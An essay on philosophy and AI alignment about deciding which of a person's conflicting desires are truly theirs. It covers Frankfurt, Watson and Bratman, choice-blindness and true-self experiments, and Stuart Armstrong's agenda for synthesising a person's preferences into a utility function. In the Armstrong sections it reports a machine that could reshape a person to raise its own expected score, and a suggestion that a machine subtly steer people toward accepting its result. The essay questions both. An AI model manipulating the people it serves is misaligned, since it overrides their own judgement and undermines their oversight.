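In his essay in the same collection, Watson objects that a second-order volition is only another desire. If a smoker wants his desire to quit to prevail over his desire to smoke, that adds one more desire to the conflict, and we still need a reason to think that this one represents him. He might not care about it, or he might even have a third-order desire against it, such as a wish to be less severe with himself. Adding a fourth-order desire wouldn't settle the matter, because being of a higher order doesn't by itself give a desire more authority.

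Frankfurt anticipated this difficulty in the original essay. He replied that when someone commits himself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question arises. Watson thinks this is arbitrary if it only means refusing to go any higher. If it means more than that, the commitment makes the desire his own without help from higher-order desires, since someone can commit himself to quitting without having any desire about his desires.

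Frankfurt developed his view further in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), as Smith and Sayre-McCord (2014) note in *Desires and Beliefs*. He compares committing oneself to a desire to checking a sum. Someone could keep checking forever, but once she is confident of the answer, she has a reason to stop. Similarly, a smoker can stop asking whether he really wants to quit when he no longer has any doubt or conflict about it. Frankfurt calls this being wholehearted.

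This is a better answer than fatigue, but confidence in a sum means something because the sum has a correct total and people who check usually get it. It is less clear what a wholehearted smoker has got right. The people who most need a criterion are also the least likely to be wholehearted, since someone who is seriously torn about smoking isn't wholehearted about either side.

Michael Bratman, a philosopher known for his work on planning, looks for an attitude distinguished by its role rather than by being higher-order. People have policies about which of their desires to count as reasons when they decide what to do. A smoker might have a policy of giving his craving no weight, even on days when it is strong. On Bratman's view, such a policy has a claim to represent where the smoker himself stands because it connects his plans and actions over time. In March he books a climbing holiday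 for July because he expects to still be off cigarettes then, and in July he keeps to the policy partly because he has booked the holiday.

Bratman's reply answers Watson's objection more directly, since most desires don't organise a person's life in this way. We could also look for the policy in what the smoker does over several months. But a harmful part can organise a person's life too. A woman with anorexia may follow strict rules about food for ten years and arrange her work, friendships and holidays around them. Bratman also requires that a person be satisfied with the policy, meaning roughly that none of their other policies conflicts with it. At the height of the illness she might meet that condition too, although after recovering she may attribute the rules to the illness rather than to herself.

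Watson proposes distinguishing what people desire from what they value. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent's face with the racket without seeing anything good in doing so. A person's values are the ends and principles that they would say, when calm and not deceiving themselves, make up a good and defensible life. Nobody can step back from all their values at once, because they would have no point of view left from which to reject them. Some people may have more than one such point of view, though Watson suspects that someone divided deeply enough has none.

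### Which part does the endorsing?

If a person consists of subagents, one of them may be doing the endorsing. For any decomposition D, let r(D) be the part that does the reflecting according to D, and let A(D) be the decomposition that this part approves. The criterion then accepts D when

A(D) = D.

Every decomposition is therefore judged by one of its own members, and there may be several that pass or none.

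Suppose a smoker throws his cigarettes away every morning and smokes with friends every evening. In the morning he describes himself as a planner troubled by a craving. In the evening he says he is really an easy-going man troubled by a scold who sounds a lot like his father. The table shows two decompositions that reproduce everything he does and says.

| | Planner and craving | Easy-going man and scold |
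|---|---|---|
| Morning | The planner reflects | The scold repeats his father's warnings |
| Evening | The craving makes excuses | The easy-going part reflects |

A smoker can be decomposed into a planner and a craving, or into an easy-going man and a scold. To test the first decomposition, we ask its reflective part, the planner, who speaks in the morning and approves of it. To test the second, we ask the easy-going man, who speaks in the evening and approves of that one. Both pass, but a friend who wants to help the part that the smoker endorses should hide the smoker's cigarettes according to the first decomposition and buy him a drink according to the second.

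The result depends on how his answers vary with the time of day.

| Morning answer | Evening answer | Which decomposition passes |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and craving | Easy-going man and scold | Both |
| Planner and craving | Planner and craving | Planner and craving |
| Easy-going man and scold | Easy-going man and scold | Easy-going man and scold |
| Easy-going man and scold | Planner and craving | Neither |

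We can use the criterion to choose between these two decompositions if the smoker gives the same answer at breakfast and after three beers. But it doesn't exclude a third decomposition, in which a part that likes to please people produces all his answers and the reflective part never speaks. We could suppose that the silent part approves of anything, including the decomposition that contains it. To rule this out, we would have to require the reflective part to speak on certain occasions, and then choose those occasions.

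We could escape the circle by using the smoker's words without asking which part produced them. For example, we could adopt whatever description he gives when he is rested, sober and well informed. We can check how long he slept and how much he drank without knowing anything about his parts.

It is harder to say why his words on those occasions should count for more. If we say that his better part is then in control, we have again assumed a decomposition. We can avoid mentioning parts by saying that tired and drunk people make more mistakes, for instance about how many cigarettes they smoked last week. This is a good reason to prefer his sober description of how he behaves. It is a weaker reason to let him decide while sober how much an evening with friends is worth, since he may be wrong about that because he is sober and alone.

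### What a person would endorse after more reflection

Someone might also object that neither the morning man nor the evening man has reflected long enough. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, proposed that humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" should guide a very powerful AI system. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. In a simple example from his proposal, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for box B if he knew this, so we should give him box B.

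Fred's case is easy because his desire stays the same and he only lacks a fact. Longer reflection can change what a person wants, and the result may depend on the order of the person's experiences. Suppose a woman who grew up in a strict religious community reads two books. One, by an elder, warns that people who leave twist the truth to justify themselves. The other, by a former member, describes how the elders keep people from leaving. If she reads the elder's book first, she may distrust the former member's and decide to stay. If she reads it second, she may recognise its warning as one of the methods the former member described and decide to leave.

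In both cases she has read the same two books, and she approves of her conclusion and how she reached it. An ideal reasoner's beliefs wouldn't depend on the order of the evidence. But reading also changes whom she trusts and what she cares about, and the rules of probability don't specify how those should change.

Yudkowsky proposes acting only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and giving less weight to a wish when extrapolating it could have many different results. We could do the same for one person by considering many possible courses of reflection. If the smoker ended up wanting to quit in 95 out of 100 of them, that would be a strong reason to take the wish seriously, but if he did so in only 50, we would have no reason to favor it over his wish to smoke.

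The number also depends on which courses we include. We would presumably include a year of conversations with a doctor and exclude a year of tobacco advertisements, but it's unclear whether to include a year of evenings with his friends. The condition that he be more the person he wishes he were has a similar problem. The morning man wishes he had more self-control and the evening man wishes he worried less, so they would start the extrapolation in different directions.

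### Explaining a choice that one didn't make

People's descriptions of themselves can be wrong even over a few seconds. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected, then asked the participant to explain the choice.

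Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. Including swaps they reported only afterwards, they detected no more than 26 per cent. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. Most then explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected, and some gave reasons that could only apply to the rejected face, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Raters who didn't know which photographs had been switched found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices.

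Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. It suggests that how sincere or detailed a self-description sounds is a poor guide to whether it is true. A smoker could explain at length why the easy-going part is the real him without realising that he is inventing the explanation as he speaks.

A preference between two strangers' faces is trivial, and a smoker who has been trying to quit for ten years presumably knows that he has been trying. Some people also gave their original reason after the swap instead of inventing a new one, saying that they had chosen a woman for her smile while holding a picture of the solemn one. However, *Choice blindness in financial decision making* extends the research to investments and pensions, and notes that many people miss such changes even when researchers take attention and engagement into account.

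A description that someone endorses by mistake may also become true. The Choice Blindness Lab's *Choice Blindness summary* (2011) describes a study, then in preparation, in which researchers used the method to move people who worried about their bodies towards a healthier ideal. If people come to prefer what they think they chose, a smoker who accepts an inaccurate description of his parts could gradually start to fit it. His later agreement would be sincere and accurate, but it wouldn't show that the description was right when he first heard it.

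### Editing a list of one's own preferences

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested whether people's corrections improve a computer's account of what they want. Each participant made 20 choices, either between two films or between two ways of handling a moral dilemma. The program described the options on ten scales that a language model had named, such as "emotional depth" for films and "privacy" for dilemmas. After each choice, some participants saw three things that the program had inferred about them and kept or removed each one. Others could change each inference on a five-point scale. (A third group chose without seeing any inferences.)

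The program then made two profiles of each person who had given corrections, one from the choices alone and one that also used the corrections. The aim was to determine which profile described the person better, without using their choices as the test.

| Task | Kind of correction | People | Change in predictive accuracy | Average preference for corrected profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | Keep or remove | 146 | +4.5 points | +0.47 |
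| Dilemmas | Change the level | 151 | +2.3 points | +0.64 |
| Films | Keep or remove | 151 | −0.7 points | +1.07 |
| Films | Change the level | 146 | +2.6 points | +1.37 |

The accuracy column shows the percentage-point change in how well the program predicted choices not used to fit the model. Preferences for the corrected profile come from a six-point scale on which positive numbers favour that profile.

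Corrections improved the predictions in three of the four groups, so people seem to know something about their preferences that 20 choices don't reveal. But people preferred the corrected profile in all four groups, including the one where the corrections didn't improve the predictions. That group also rated the corrected model's predictions as more accurate, on pairs picked mainly because the two models disagreed about them.

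People may like a profile because it repeats what they have just told the program. Or the corrected profile may describe their taste in films correctly even though it doesn't help predict 20 choices, in which case prediction is the wrong test. Caution is also needed because the last two columns don't describe exactly the same profiles. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured accuracy with settings they tuned afterwards, while participants judged profiles made with the settings in use at the time.

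The experiment concerns weights on scales, not subagents, but the same thing could happen with a list of parts. Participants could correct only the scales the program offered. A smoker who chooses between "planner and craving" and "easy-going man and scold" may pick the better of the two even if neither describes him well.

### What observers call the true self

Anyone applying this criterion must also decide which of a person's remarks express the real person, and that decision may depend on the observer's own morals. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe tested this in 2014. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated two of their experiments with 803 Americans. Participants imagined someone very different from themselves whose behaviour had changed, and judged how much the change reflected that person's true self.

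Changes for the better seemed to reflect the true self more than changes for the worse. *Reply to decision letter #372* reports average ratings of 68.4 for morally good changes and 54.9 for bad ones. Ratings also differed by politics, with liberals and conservatives each giving higher ratings than the other group to changes towards their own side's values.

The political effect was small in the original experiment (partial eta squared of 0.04) and much larger in the replication (0.35). Partial eta squared measures how much of the variation an effect accounts for, after setting aside the other effects in the analysis. The effect was in the same direction in both studies, but the sizes aren't strictly comparable because Lee and Feldman used a different rating scale and let people call themselves independent.

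*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (2015) reports five experiments on related judgements. Whether people think that someone values a thing, or has shown weakness of will, can depend on whether they approve of what that person did. This is a problem for a friend who wants to let the smoker decide. A friend who disapproves of smoking will tend to treat what the smoker says in the morning as his real view and what he says in the evening as an excuse, while a friend who finds him dull when he is sober may do the reverse.

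### Therapies that name parts

Therapists who practise Internal Family Systems, which Richard Schwartz developed in the 1980s, ask clients directly about their parts. A client might describe a part that criticises her and another that drinks to calm her down. The therapist asks how she feels towards the critical part. If she says that she hates it, the therapist treats the hatred as coming from another part and asks that part to step back. They continue until she feels curious or compassionate, which the therapist takes as a sign that her "Self" is present. In Internal Family Systems, every client is assumed to have a Self, which is not one of the parts.

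This may be a kind and useful way to talk to someone in conflict with herself, but as a test of the decomposition it is circular in the way described above. The therapist counts an answer as the Self's only if it is welcoming, so nothing the client says can count as the Self rejecting a part.

Clients could also be finding parts because therapists ask for them. There is little direct evidence about this. Trials of the therapy have mostly been small and have measured symptoms. Nancy Shadick and co-authors, for example, tested it in 2013 on 79 people with rheumatoid arthritis and measured outcomes such as pain and depression. A client can feel better after talking to her inner critic whether or not she had one before therapy. Psychiatrists have disagreed for decades about whether therapists' suggestions help produce the separate identities of patients with multiple personalities, which is a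 more extreme version of the same question.

A better test would randomly assign similar clients to therapists who use different lists of parts, then have other interviewers, who don't know the lists, ask each client what parts they have. If the clients' answers matched their therapists' lists, suggestion would be the likely explanation. The descriptions would deserve more trust if clients with similar troubles described similar parts whichever therapist they saw. Choice blindness experiments give some reason to expect suggestion to matter, because people sounded, on average, about as confident explaining choices they had never made as explaining real ones.

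### Huckleberry Finn and the contented informer

Sometimes a person sincerely endorses the wrong part. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is stealing, and his conscience torments him. He sets out in a canoe to report Jim, but when two men ask who is on the raft, he can't do it, and he lies to protect his friend. Afterwards he thinks he was weak and did wrong.

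At this point Huck believes, on reflection, that he ought to turn Jim in. On Watson's account, this is what he values, and his sympathy for Jim is a desire that he acted on against his values, like the squash player's urge to hit his opponent with his racket. On Frankfurt's account, Huck resembles the unwilling addict if he wishes he had followed his conscience. A friend who helped the part that Huck endorses would help him send Jim back to slavery.

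Later in the book, Huck writes a letter that would give Jim away, remembers how good Jim has been to him, and tears it up, deciding to go to hell instead. Frankfurt's account handles this scene better because it doesn't require second-order volitions to be moral, so Huck may now want to act on his friendship even though he still thinks doing so is wicked. But the same friendship moved him in the canoe, and it would be strange if it became part of the real Huck only when he stopped resisting it.

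Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder have suggested that a desire belongs to a person to the extent that it fits with the rest of what they want and believe, whether or not they approve of it. Huck's sympathy fits well with how he treats Jim throughout the rest of the journey. This gives the right verdict on Huck, but it drops his endorsement as the test. One could also keep his endorsement as one consideration among several, much as Armstrong treats meta-preferences as weights in a formal synthesis.

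Most modern readers are certain that Huck's sympathy is the better part of him, and they are surely right about slavery. But the true-self experiments suggest that a reader who approved of slavery would have been just as certain that the real Huck was the one who wrote the letter.

Indoctrination raises a different problem, because it may leave no better impulse for anyone to side with. A government might take a boy from his parents at six and train him to inform on his neighbours. At thirty he wants to inform on them, wants to go on wanting to, and has arranged his life around it. He has no doubts, so he is wholehearted in Frankfurt's sense, and his policies are as stable as Bratman's account requires. Watson raises the same difficulty about the citizens of *Brave New World*, who might well have the desires they want to have. He accepts that it applies to his own account as much as to Frankfurt's.

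One remedy is to discount an endorsement if the person would reject it on learning how it came about. This would help someone whose training depended on lies, but not the informer, who remembers his training, knows what it was for, and is grateful for it. We could discount his endorsement anyway because nobody should treat a child like that. But all parents teach their children what to care about, and a woman who grew up among kind people and approves of kindness didn't choose her upbringing either. To count her endorsement and not his, we have to judge that her upbringing was good and his was not, and he would disagree.

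## Armstrong's programme of normative assumptions and meta-preferences

We could watch the informer and the kind woman for years without learning which had the better upbringing, so we have to judge that ourselves. Stuart Armstrong thinks every account of what a person wants relies on such judgements, which he calls normative assumptions. He has looked for a small set of them that would let an AI system work out the rest of a person's preferences.

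### What the assumptions add

In *Normative assumptions*, a post about regret, Armstrong defines a normative assumption as one that distinguishes between two pairs of planner and reward function that produce the same policy. Suppose a man drinks wine every evening, and we think it equally likely that he wants to be sober but weakens after dark and that he simply wants the wine. Every morning he says he wishes he had stayed sober. Both explanations predict this, since a man who wanted the wine might say it to please his wife, so his words leave the odds at one to one. If we assume that people's expressed regrets are usually sincere, the odds might move to nine to one that he wants to be sober. Starting with those odds would have had the same effect, though Armstrong notes that one method may be easier to compute than the other.

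No later observation could show that we should have changed the odds by a different amount, so Armstrong concludes that the assumption is part of the definition of what the man wants. We can still ask whether we are content with that definition.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* connects this with the philosopher David Hume's argument that descriptions of how things are can't establish how they ought to be without a further assumption. The paper treats behaviour as an "is" and the reward function as an "ought". A statement such as "he wants to be sober" works as an "ought" when a helper uses it to decide what to do for the man. The parallel is not obvious because the statement looks like one more description of him.

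People often agree when they judge what others want. The impossibility argument applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share assumptions that we did not learn from observation. But we don't share all of them. In research they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People have also disagreed about which answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles is rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can change how people describe their own values. Someone would therefore have to decide whose assumptions an AI system should copy and when to measure them.

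### A stance taken in order to help

Dennett's observers, Jones and Brown, ascribed desires to Ella so that they could bet on what she would do. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong says that we also ascribe preferences in order to satisfy them. He argues that a person's preferences are an interpretation we choose for a purpose, not a fact about the person, and that the best interpretation for predicting someone may be a bad one for helping them. For example, a machine that assumed a smoker was fully rational could predict every cigarette she smokes, and then try to help her by buying more.

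The two purposes seem alike to us because we use empathy for both. We predict other people partly by imagining them as versions of ourselves, with similar goals and lapses, and this also gives us a view of what they want. Armstrong suspects that our goals and our ways of predicting people evolved together. He compares the result to explaining a storm by saying that Thor is angry, which feels simpler than electromagnetism only because we are good at recognising anger. On his view, a superintelligent machine that predicted us perfectly and decided that we were fully rational "would not be wrong".

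The post responded to a commenter called Veedrac, who was not persuaded. Veedrac replied that we could measure temperature on a scale that gives hotter things lower numbers, and that this scale would be about as simple as the usual one. Nobody concludes from this that which of two things is hotter is a matter of interpretation. In the same way, Veedrac argued, being able to reverse a reward function shows only that the function is a notation, whereas people really do like some things and suffer from others, and a helper should care about that. Armstrong answered that an outside observer would not find any specific set of preferences in us, but that it is enough to have preferences in a subjective sense, which our empathy and self-reflection can partly define.

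Veedrac's comparison is a good reply to the most perverse explanations. If we agree that a helper should reduce suffering, we can reject the idea that a screaming man is enjoying himself. The comparison is less useful for inner conflict, where the feelings on both sides are real. A smoker enjoys her cigarette and is miserable about it an hour later. Knowing exactly how both moments feel would not tell us how much weight to give each.

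### Poker, presents and random numbers

An appendix to the *Occam's razor* paper looks for preferences inside the process that produces a choice. In its example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, and her full house loses only if he holds the two remaining tens, one of the 990 pairs he could have. But Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so the better hand now takes the money.

Alice may have called because she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, and have called because she judges from his confidence that he will win and wants him to enjoy a big victory. The two reward functions are exact opposites. If we could read the program in her head, we might find that it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above a half, or estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are below a half. We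 could then infer which reward function she has, provided that the parts of the program mean what their names suggest. For a human Alice, we would need an assumption about which brain activity represents winning.

Regret is a more accessible source of evidence. In Armstrong's example, somebody receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, says "I'm happy with my gift" after getting the sword, and says "I'm unhappy with my gift" after getting the iPhone. Let α be how much more they want the sword than the phone, β how much they want to say they are happy whatever the gift, and γ and δ how much more they want to say so after getting the sword and the phone respectively. If the person is rational, their words show that

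β + γ ≥ 0 and β + δ ≤ 0.

If the person always does the opposite of what they want, both inequalities reverse. The person did not choose which gift arrived, so neither inequality contains α, and we have learned nothing about whether they want the sword. If we assume that expressions of regret are accurate, we can add α ≥ 0.

This still allows for someone who wants the sword, tries to hide it, and lies badly. We could exclude that possibility by letting the person influence which gift they get. If they repeatedly choose the sword and then say they are glad to have it, the simplest explanation is that they act and speak rationally. Simplicity helps here because the assumption about regret has already distinguished their preferences from the opposite ones.

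The assumption is unreliable. Someone thanking a formal but beloved aunt may say nothing true about the gift, and a commenter pointed out that if a person regretted every choice, we would learn nothing from their regretting this one. We could add exceptions for such cases, but if the list grew long, it would again be hard to tell complicated biases from complicated wants. Armstrong also warns that a machine given only this assumption might simply minimise regret.

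In a sequel, also called *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong proposes that we first identify the emotions and life stories that people treat as important, then let a machine use them to interpret what people say they want. Simply using all their answers would be unreliable because people lie and mislead themselves, and asking them to label which of their statements are lies would mean relying on their statements again.

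Armstrong's example is anchoring, in which people offer more for a product after hearing a large random number. In a second version, they offer more because the seller has complimented them or less because the seller has insulted them. In a third, the whole exchange will be broadcast to the world. He calls the effect of the random number a bias and the effect of the public insult perfectly rational, and he puts the private insult somewhere in between. The change in price could be the same in each case, but we judge it differently because the stories we tell about ourselves include pride and reputation but not random numbers.

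This seems to describe correctly how people judge one another. It also means that rationality is largely a view about what should not matter, and people differ on that. A commenter observed that if someone enjoyed anchoring on numbers, the extra money would just be what they paid for that enjoyment.

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility for how many assumptions a machine would need. In the optimistic case, we label a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", and the machine forms roughly our idea of a preference. It can then learn the rest from psychology papers, novels and Wikipedia. In the pessimistic case, preferences and biases share so much machinery in the brain that a few labels can't separate them. Disgust, for instance, contributes to some people's moral views about purity. The machine would then treat psychology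 papers merely as text that people were likely to write, because it would lack the idea of a preference needed to understand them as evidence.

Today's language models, trained on much of this literature, readily classify anchoring as a bias and a liking for chocolate as a preference. This is some reason for optimism, but Armstrong is worried about cases beyond the labelled examples, where people often disagree too. The commenter Sammy Martin suggested reducing the number of labels by comparing what people do with what they approve of. A wish should influence both, whereas many biases influence one more than the other. This would help with the smoker who disapproves of her own smoking, as long as we assume that the mismatch between her behaviour and her approval comes from bias and not from a wish to look respectable.

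### From passing comparisons to one utility function

Armstrong's 2019 research agenda combines these ideas in a single procedure. According to Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI system infers most of the person's preferences, while people supply the assumptions, definitions and method of combining the results. The output is a utility function for one person at about one moment. Armstrong estimated a 10 per cent chance, or a little more, that this approach could lead to safe AI.

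Armstrong defines a partial preference as a comparison of two situations along one axis inside a person's mental model, with everything else held constant. For example, a woman deciding whether to reveal her friend Anna's embarrassing secret at dinner has two partial preferences when she thinks "it would be fun to tell them" and "Anna would be hurt if I did". The agenda's basic normative assumption is that such comparisons count as preferences. This avoids the impossibility argument by using what happens inside the brain as well as behaviour. Armstrong accepts that, as a result, two people who behaved identically in every situation could want different things, as the two Alices might.

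At any moment the woman has only a few of these comparisons in mind. To find the others, the procedure uses one-step hypothetical questions, which must not put her in an unusual state of mind. It could ask her "Would you tell the story if Anna were there?" but could not give her a long lecture on the ethics of secrets. Most of the questions would never be asked, so the machine would have to estimate her answers.

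A machine that both learns what someone wants and tries to satisfy it may also have a reason to change the person, as another appendix to the *Occam's razor* paper shows. Say that a man left alone will get 20 points out of a possible 100 by his own standards, and can't do better. The machine could turn him into someone who counts tiles all day, which costs him only 2 of his 20 points. If it gives a 5 per cent probability to the theory that whatever he pursues after the change is what he really wants, and he would get the full 100 on that theory, then its expected score is

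0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 18 = 22.1,

which is better than 20. The agenda tries to prevent this by fixing the preferences at one time and removing the machine's incentive to influence the answers.

The next step is grounding, which means finding what the symbols in her mental model refer to. Armstrong would look for activity in her brain that lets us predict something outside it, such as a signal that rises when Anna's interests are at stake. The signal need not match Anna perfectly, because each concept has a web of connotations, meaning other things that usually vary with it in ordinary life. This method risks overfitting, since a search through enough complicated combinations of brain activity could find one that matched almost anything.

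The connotations also help when a concept stops making sense. People who want "natural" food usually assume that it is healthy, traditional and free of pollution. These connotations still apply to a food grown in an entirely new way, even if nobody can say whether it is natural. The agenda gives the person's preferences less weight in very strange situations, such as one where plants are conscious.

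The machine then groups similar partial preferences and generalises each group into a standard for comparing any two possible worlds. A fear of one dark alley might become a general aversion to pain, violence and theft. The procedure is also meant to remove factual mistakes. If a man wants to go out with someone only because he wrongly thinks it would make him happy and respected, the machine keeps his wishes for happiness and respect and steers him away from the date.

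The machine puts the groups' preferences on a common scale, weights each group by how strongly the person holds its preferences, and adds up the results. Suppose that the woman's enjoyment of gossip has a weight of 3 and her loyalty to Anna a weight of 2. Telling the secret gains 3 and loses 2, so it ranks above keeping quiet.

But she may also have a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how to combine them. For example, she may wish she cared less about gossip. In the synthesis, that wish lowers the weight of the gossip group by an amount that depends on how strongly she holds it.

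| Her meta-preference | Gossip | Loyalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.0 | Tells |
| Halves the weight of gossip | 1.5 | 2.0 | Keeps quiet |
| Cuts the weight of gossip by a fifth | 2.4 | 2.0 | Tells |
| Cuts it by a fifth, with the effect of such wishes doubled | 1.8 | 2.0 | Keeps quiet |

It takes a cut of more than a third to reverse the result. A higher-level preference can therefore lose to a lower-level one, as when a vague wish to be a better person loses to a strong taste for gossip. This partly answers Watson's question about why higher-order desires should have more authority, since here their influence is limited by their weight.

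The last row of the table includes a meta-preference about the synthesis itself. A philosopher might want considered wishes to count for more, or simple principles to outweigh complicated ones. Armstrong lets such preferences change how the machine combines the others but not dictate the result, so he would accept "give simple preferences extra weight" but not "my final utility function must be simple". The machine combines the highest-level preferences first, using the default method, and then works down.

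Armstrong thinks that preferences about what sort of person to be are more fragile than preferences about the world, and that a smooth minimum may be a better default for them than addition, because it stays close to the lowest score. Suppose one evening makes the woman very amusing company but a disloyal friend, with scores of 5 and 0, while another gives her 2 on both. The first evening has the higher sum, 5 against 4, but a smooth minimum favours the second because its lowest score is 2 rather than 0.

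Finally, the procedure has checks against disaster. The synthesis includes a strong preference that nobody should die, which should count against any combination of smaller preferences that would accidentally lead to deaths. People could also inspect the finished utility function and reject it. But the procedure has no check for wickedness, and Armstrong acknowledges that the synthesis for an evil person will be evil. It would remove the informer's false beliefs about his neighbours, if he had any, and keep his sincere wish to inform on them.

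### Where subagents could come in

Armstrong's agenda is a way to select and weight preferences rather than agents. The woman's gossip group has no beliefs of its own and makes no plans, and Armstrong does not suggest negotiating with it.

Armstrong has discussed subagents elsewhere, with the example of a program that has to grip an object. In one version, the part responsible for gripping lists turning on the radio as a way to grip the object. It tries that, fails, and then grips the object normally. In another version, the same part has two goals, gripping and enjoyment, and turns on the radio for enjoyment. The radio comes on in both versions, but Armstrong calls the part a subagent with its own preferences only in the second. In a follow-up, *Preferences in subpieces of hierarchical systems*, he sets subagents aside and asks whether we can deduce the goals of the whole system when its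 pieces may be inefficient at their jobs.

We could still treat the groups in the synthesis as subagents, since each has something like a goal and some influence on the total. The weighted sum would then be the aggregation rule. But the groups would count as a decomposition in the sense used so far only if they also reproduced the woman's behaviour, which the synthesis isn't designed to do. It may imply that she should keep quiet even though she tells everyone. We would have to add a planner that explains why she fails, and choosing a planner raises all the earlier problems again.

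The groups also depend on how someone defines similarity. Suppose half of the weight of 3 comes from the fun of telling the story and half from feeling close to the people she tells. If both belong to a gossip group, halving that group leaves 1.5, and loyalty outweighs it. If the machine puts the feeling of closeness in a friendship group, her meta-preference halves only the fun. The weight for telling the secret is then 0.75 + 1.5 = 2.25, and she tells it. The number of parts she has would also change with the definition.

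Armstrong suggests that a person's own concepts could guide the grouping. Someone who wants to be free of bias has some idea of what a bias is, and the machine could use that idea to sort the rest. In the woman's case, the machine would have to find out what she meant by "gossip" when she wished she liked it less. She may never have thought about whether "gossip" included feeling close to her listeners.

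### Objections to the synthesis

*Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018) was Armstrong's earlier attempt at a synthesis. A commenter complained that there are "a million different ways" to formalise human values and that Armstrong had not explained why he chose his. The later agenda also contains many such choices. Armstrong hopes they won't matter much, because he wants a result that is adequate and avoids disasters, and he distrusts attempts to find an elegant or optimal one.

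This hope is more reasonable than it looks from the table. Suppose the woman could tell an equally embarrassing story about herself, which would give her two thirds of the fun and hurt nobody. Telling that story scores 2 with the original weights, compared with 1 for telling Anna's secret and 0 for silence, and it remains the best choice in every row of the table. Armstrong thinks compromises like this are nearly always available and will be easier to find in a future with vast resources.

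But the synthesis could recommend the same story at dinner under both ways of grouping the woman's preferences, and we would still have two lists of her parts. Someone designing a safe machine may not care which list is right, but someone choosing between decompositions has to. The weights also matter again when a decision leaves no room for compromise, such as how to answer if Anna's husband asks directly whether she is having an affair.

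Generalising a preference can also require more than statistics. One commenter values positive conscious experiences but has no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. The commenter doubted that standard machine learning could extend the preference to such systems. Armstrong agreed that machine learning was not yet up to it and classed the problem as one of symbol grounding, which does not make it easier to solve.

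*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* makes a similar complaint about the whole design. Finding the partial preferences and translating them may be most of the work, and the agenda gives little detail on how to do either. For example, somebody who wants to be "healthy" might be happy to become a cyborg, while somebody who wants to preserve their present organs would refuse. With today's medicine the two wishes lead to the same choices, so a machine that describes the body in different terms from ours could easily generalise the wrong one. The post also raises doubts about using meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous to act on.

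Another commenter went further, saying there are no "actual preferences" to check the machine's answer against, because a human being is a cluster of atoms and has preferences only relative to some model of a human. Armstrong largely agrees, since he describes the utility function as constructed rather than discovered. That makes it hard to say what would count as a mistake in the synthesis. He answers that we can judge the result by some higher-level views that fit badly into the synthesis, such as a fear of ending up in a world that merely looks good. In practice, then, the final test is whether we find the result acceptable. That is a sensible precaution for an engineer, but it won't settle a disagreement about whether the real Huckleberry Finn is the one who protects Jim.

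Some meta-preferences refer to themselves. "Ignore all simple meta-preferences" is itself simple, so obeying it means ignoring it, and once we ignore it we have no reason to keep ignoring it. We can avoid this paradox by giving it a strength *s* between 0 and 1 and supposing that it removes a fraction *s* of every simple meta-preference, including itself. Then *s* = 1 − *s*, so its strength is one half, but nobody who held the meta-preference chose that strength. Armstrong's usual remedy is to let each meta-preference refer only to those below it, and he expects some formal method to deal with the remaining paradoxes.

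He worries more that when a machine tells people "this is what you really want", many will say no because a machine said it. He suggests involving the person in the construction. More surprisingly, he also suggests that if we were confident the result was safe, we might want the machine to steer the person subtly towards accepting it. A commenter asked why the machine shouldn't just let people object and change the result. Letting them do so seems better, particularly in a programme that uses short questions to avoid shaping the replies.

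### When the concepts themselves give way

By 2022, Armstrong was concentrating on what happens when the ideas behind a goal stop fitting the world, which he calls model splintering. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he gives the example of the ether, the substance that physicists once thought carried light. When they gave up the ether, some of the results they had expressed in terms of it remained true, and they had to find a new framework and extend the old results into it. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to do the same for goals.

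The 2019 agenda already needed something like this for people who want "natural" food, but it mostly handled strange situations by giving preferences less weight in them. That is a poor solution when the person is actually in the strange situation. Suppose Anna develops dementia and begins to tell her own secret to strangers. The woman's loyalty used to mean respecting Anna's wishes, protecting her reputation and keeping quiet, but she can no longer do all three. The woman has to decide which of them her loyalty was about, and may find that nothing she thought or did before Anna's illness settles it.

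Physicists could test their new framework by experiment. The woman can ask what she would have said a year ago, or what Anna would have wanted, but she has to decide for herself whether those are the right questions.

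## One case judged by every criterion, and what to do when they disagree

We can see how much the choice of criterion matters by applying each one to the smoker discussed earlier, who ends half of her working days with a cigarette, 30 per cent with gum and 20 per cent with nothing. This requires more facts about her, and all the facts that follow are imaginary.

She is a nurse, and the record covers 200 working days. On 100 of them she finishes at the same time as some colleagues and joins them outside the hospital, where they smoke before going home. She has a cigarette on 80 of those days, gum on 10 and nothing on 10. On the other 100 days she leaves alone, and has a cigarette on 20, gum on 50 and nothing on 30.

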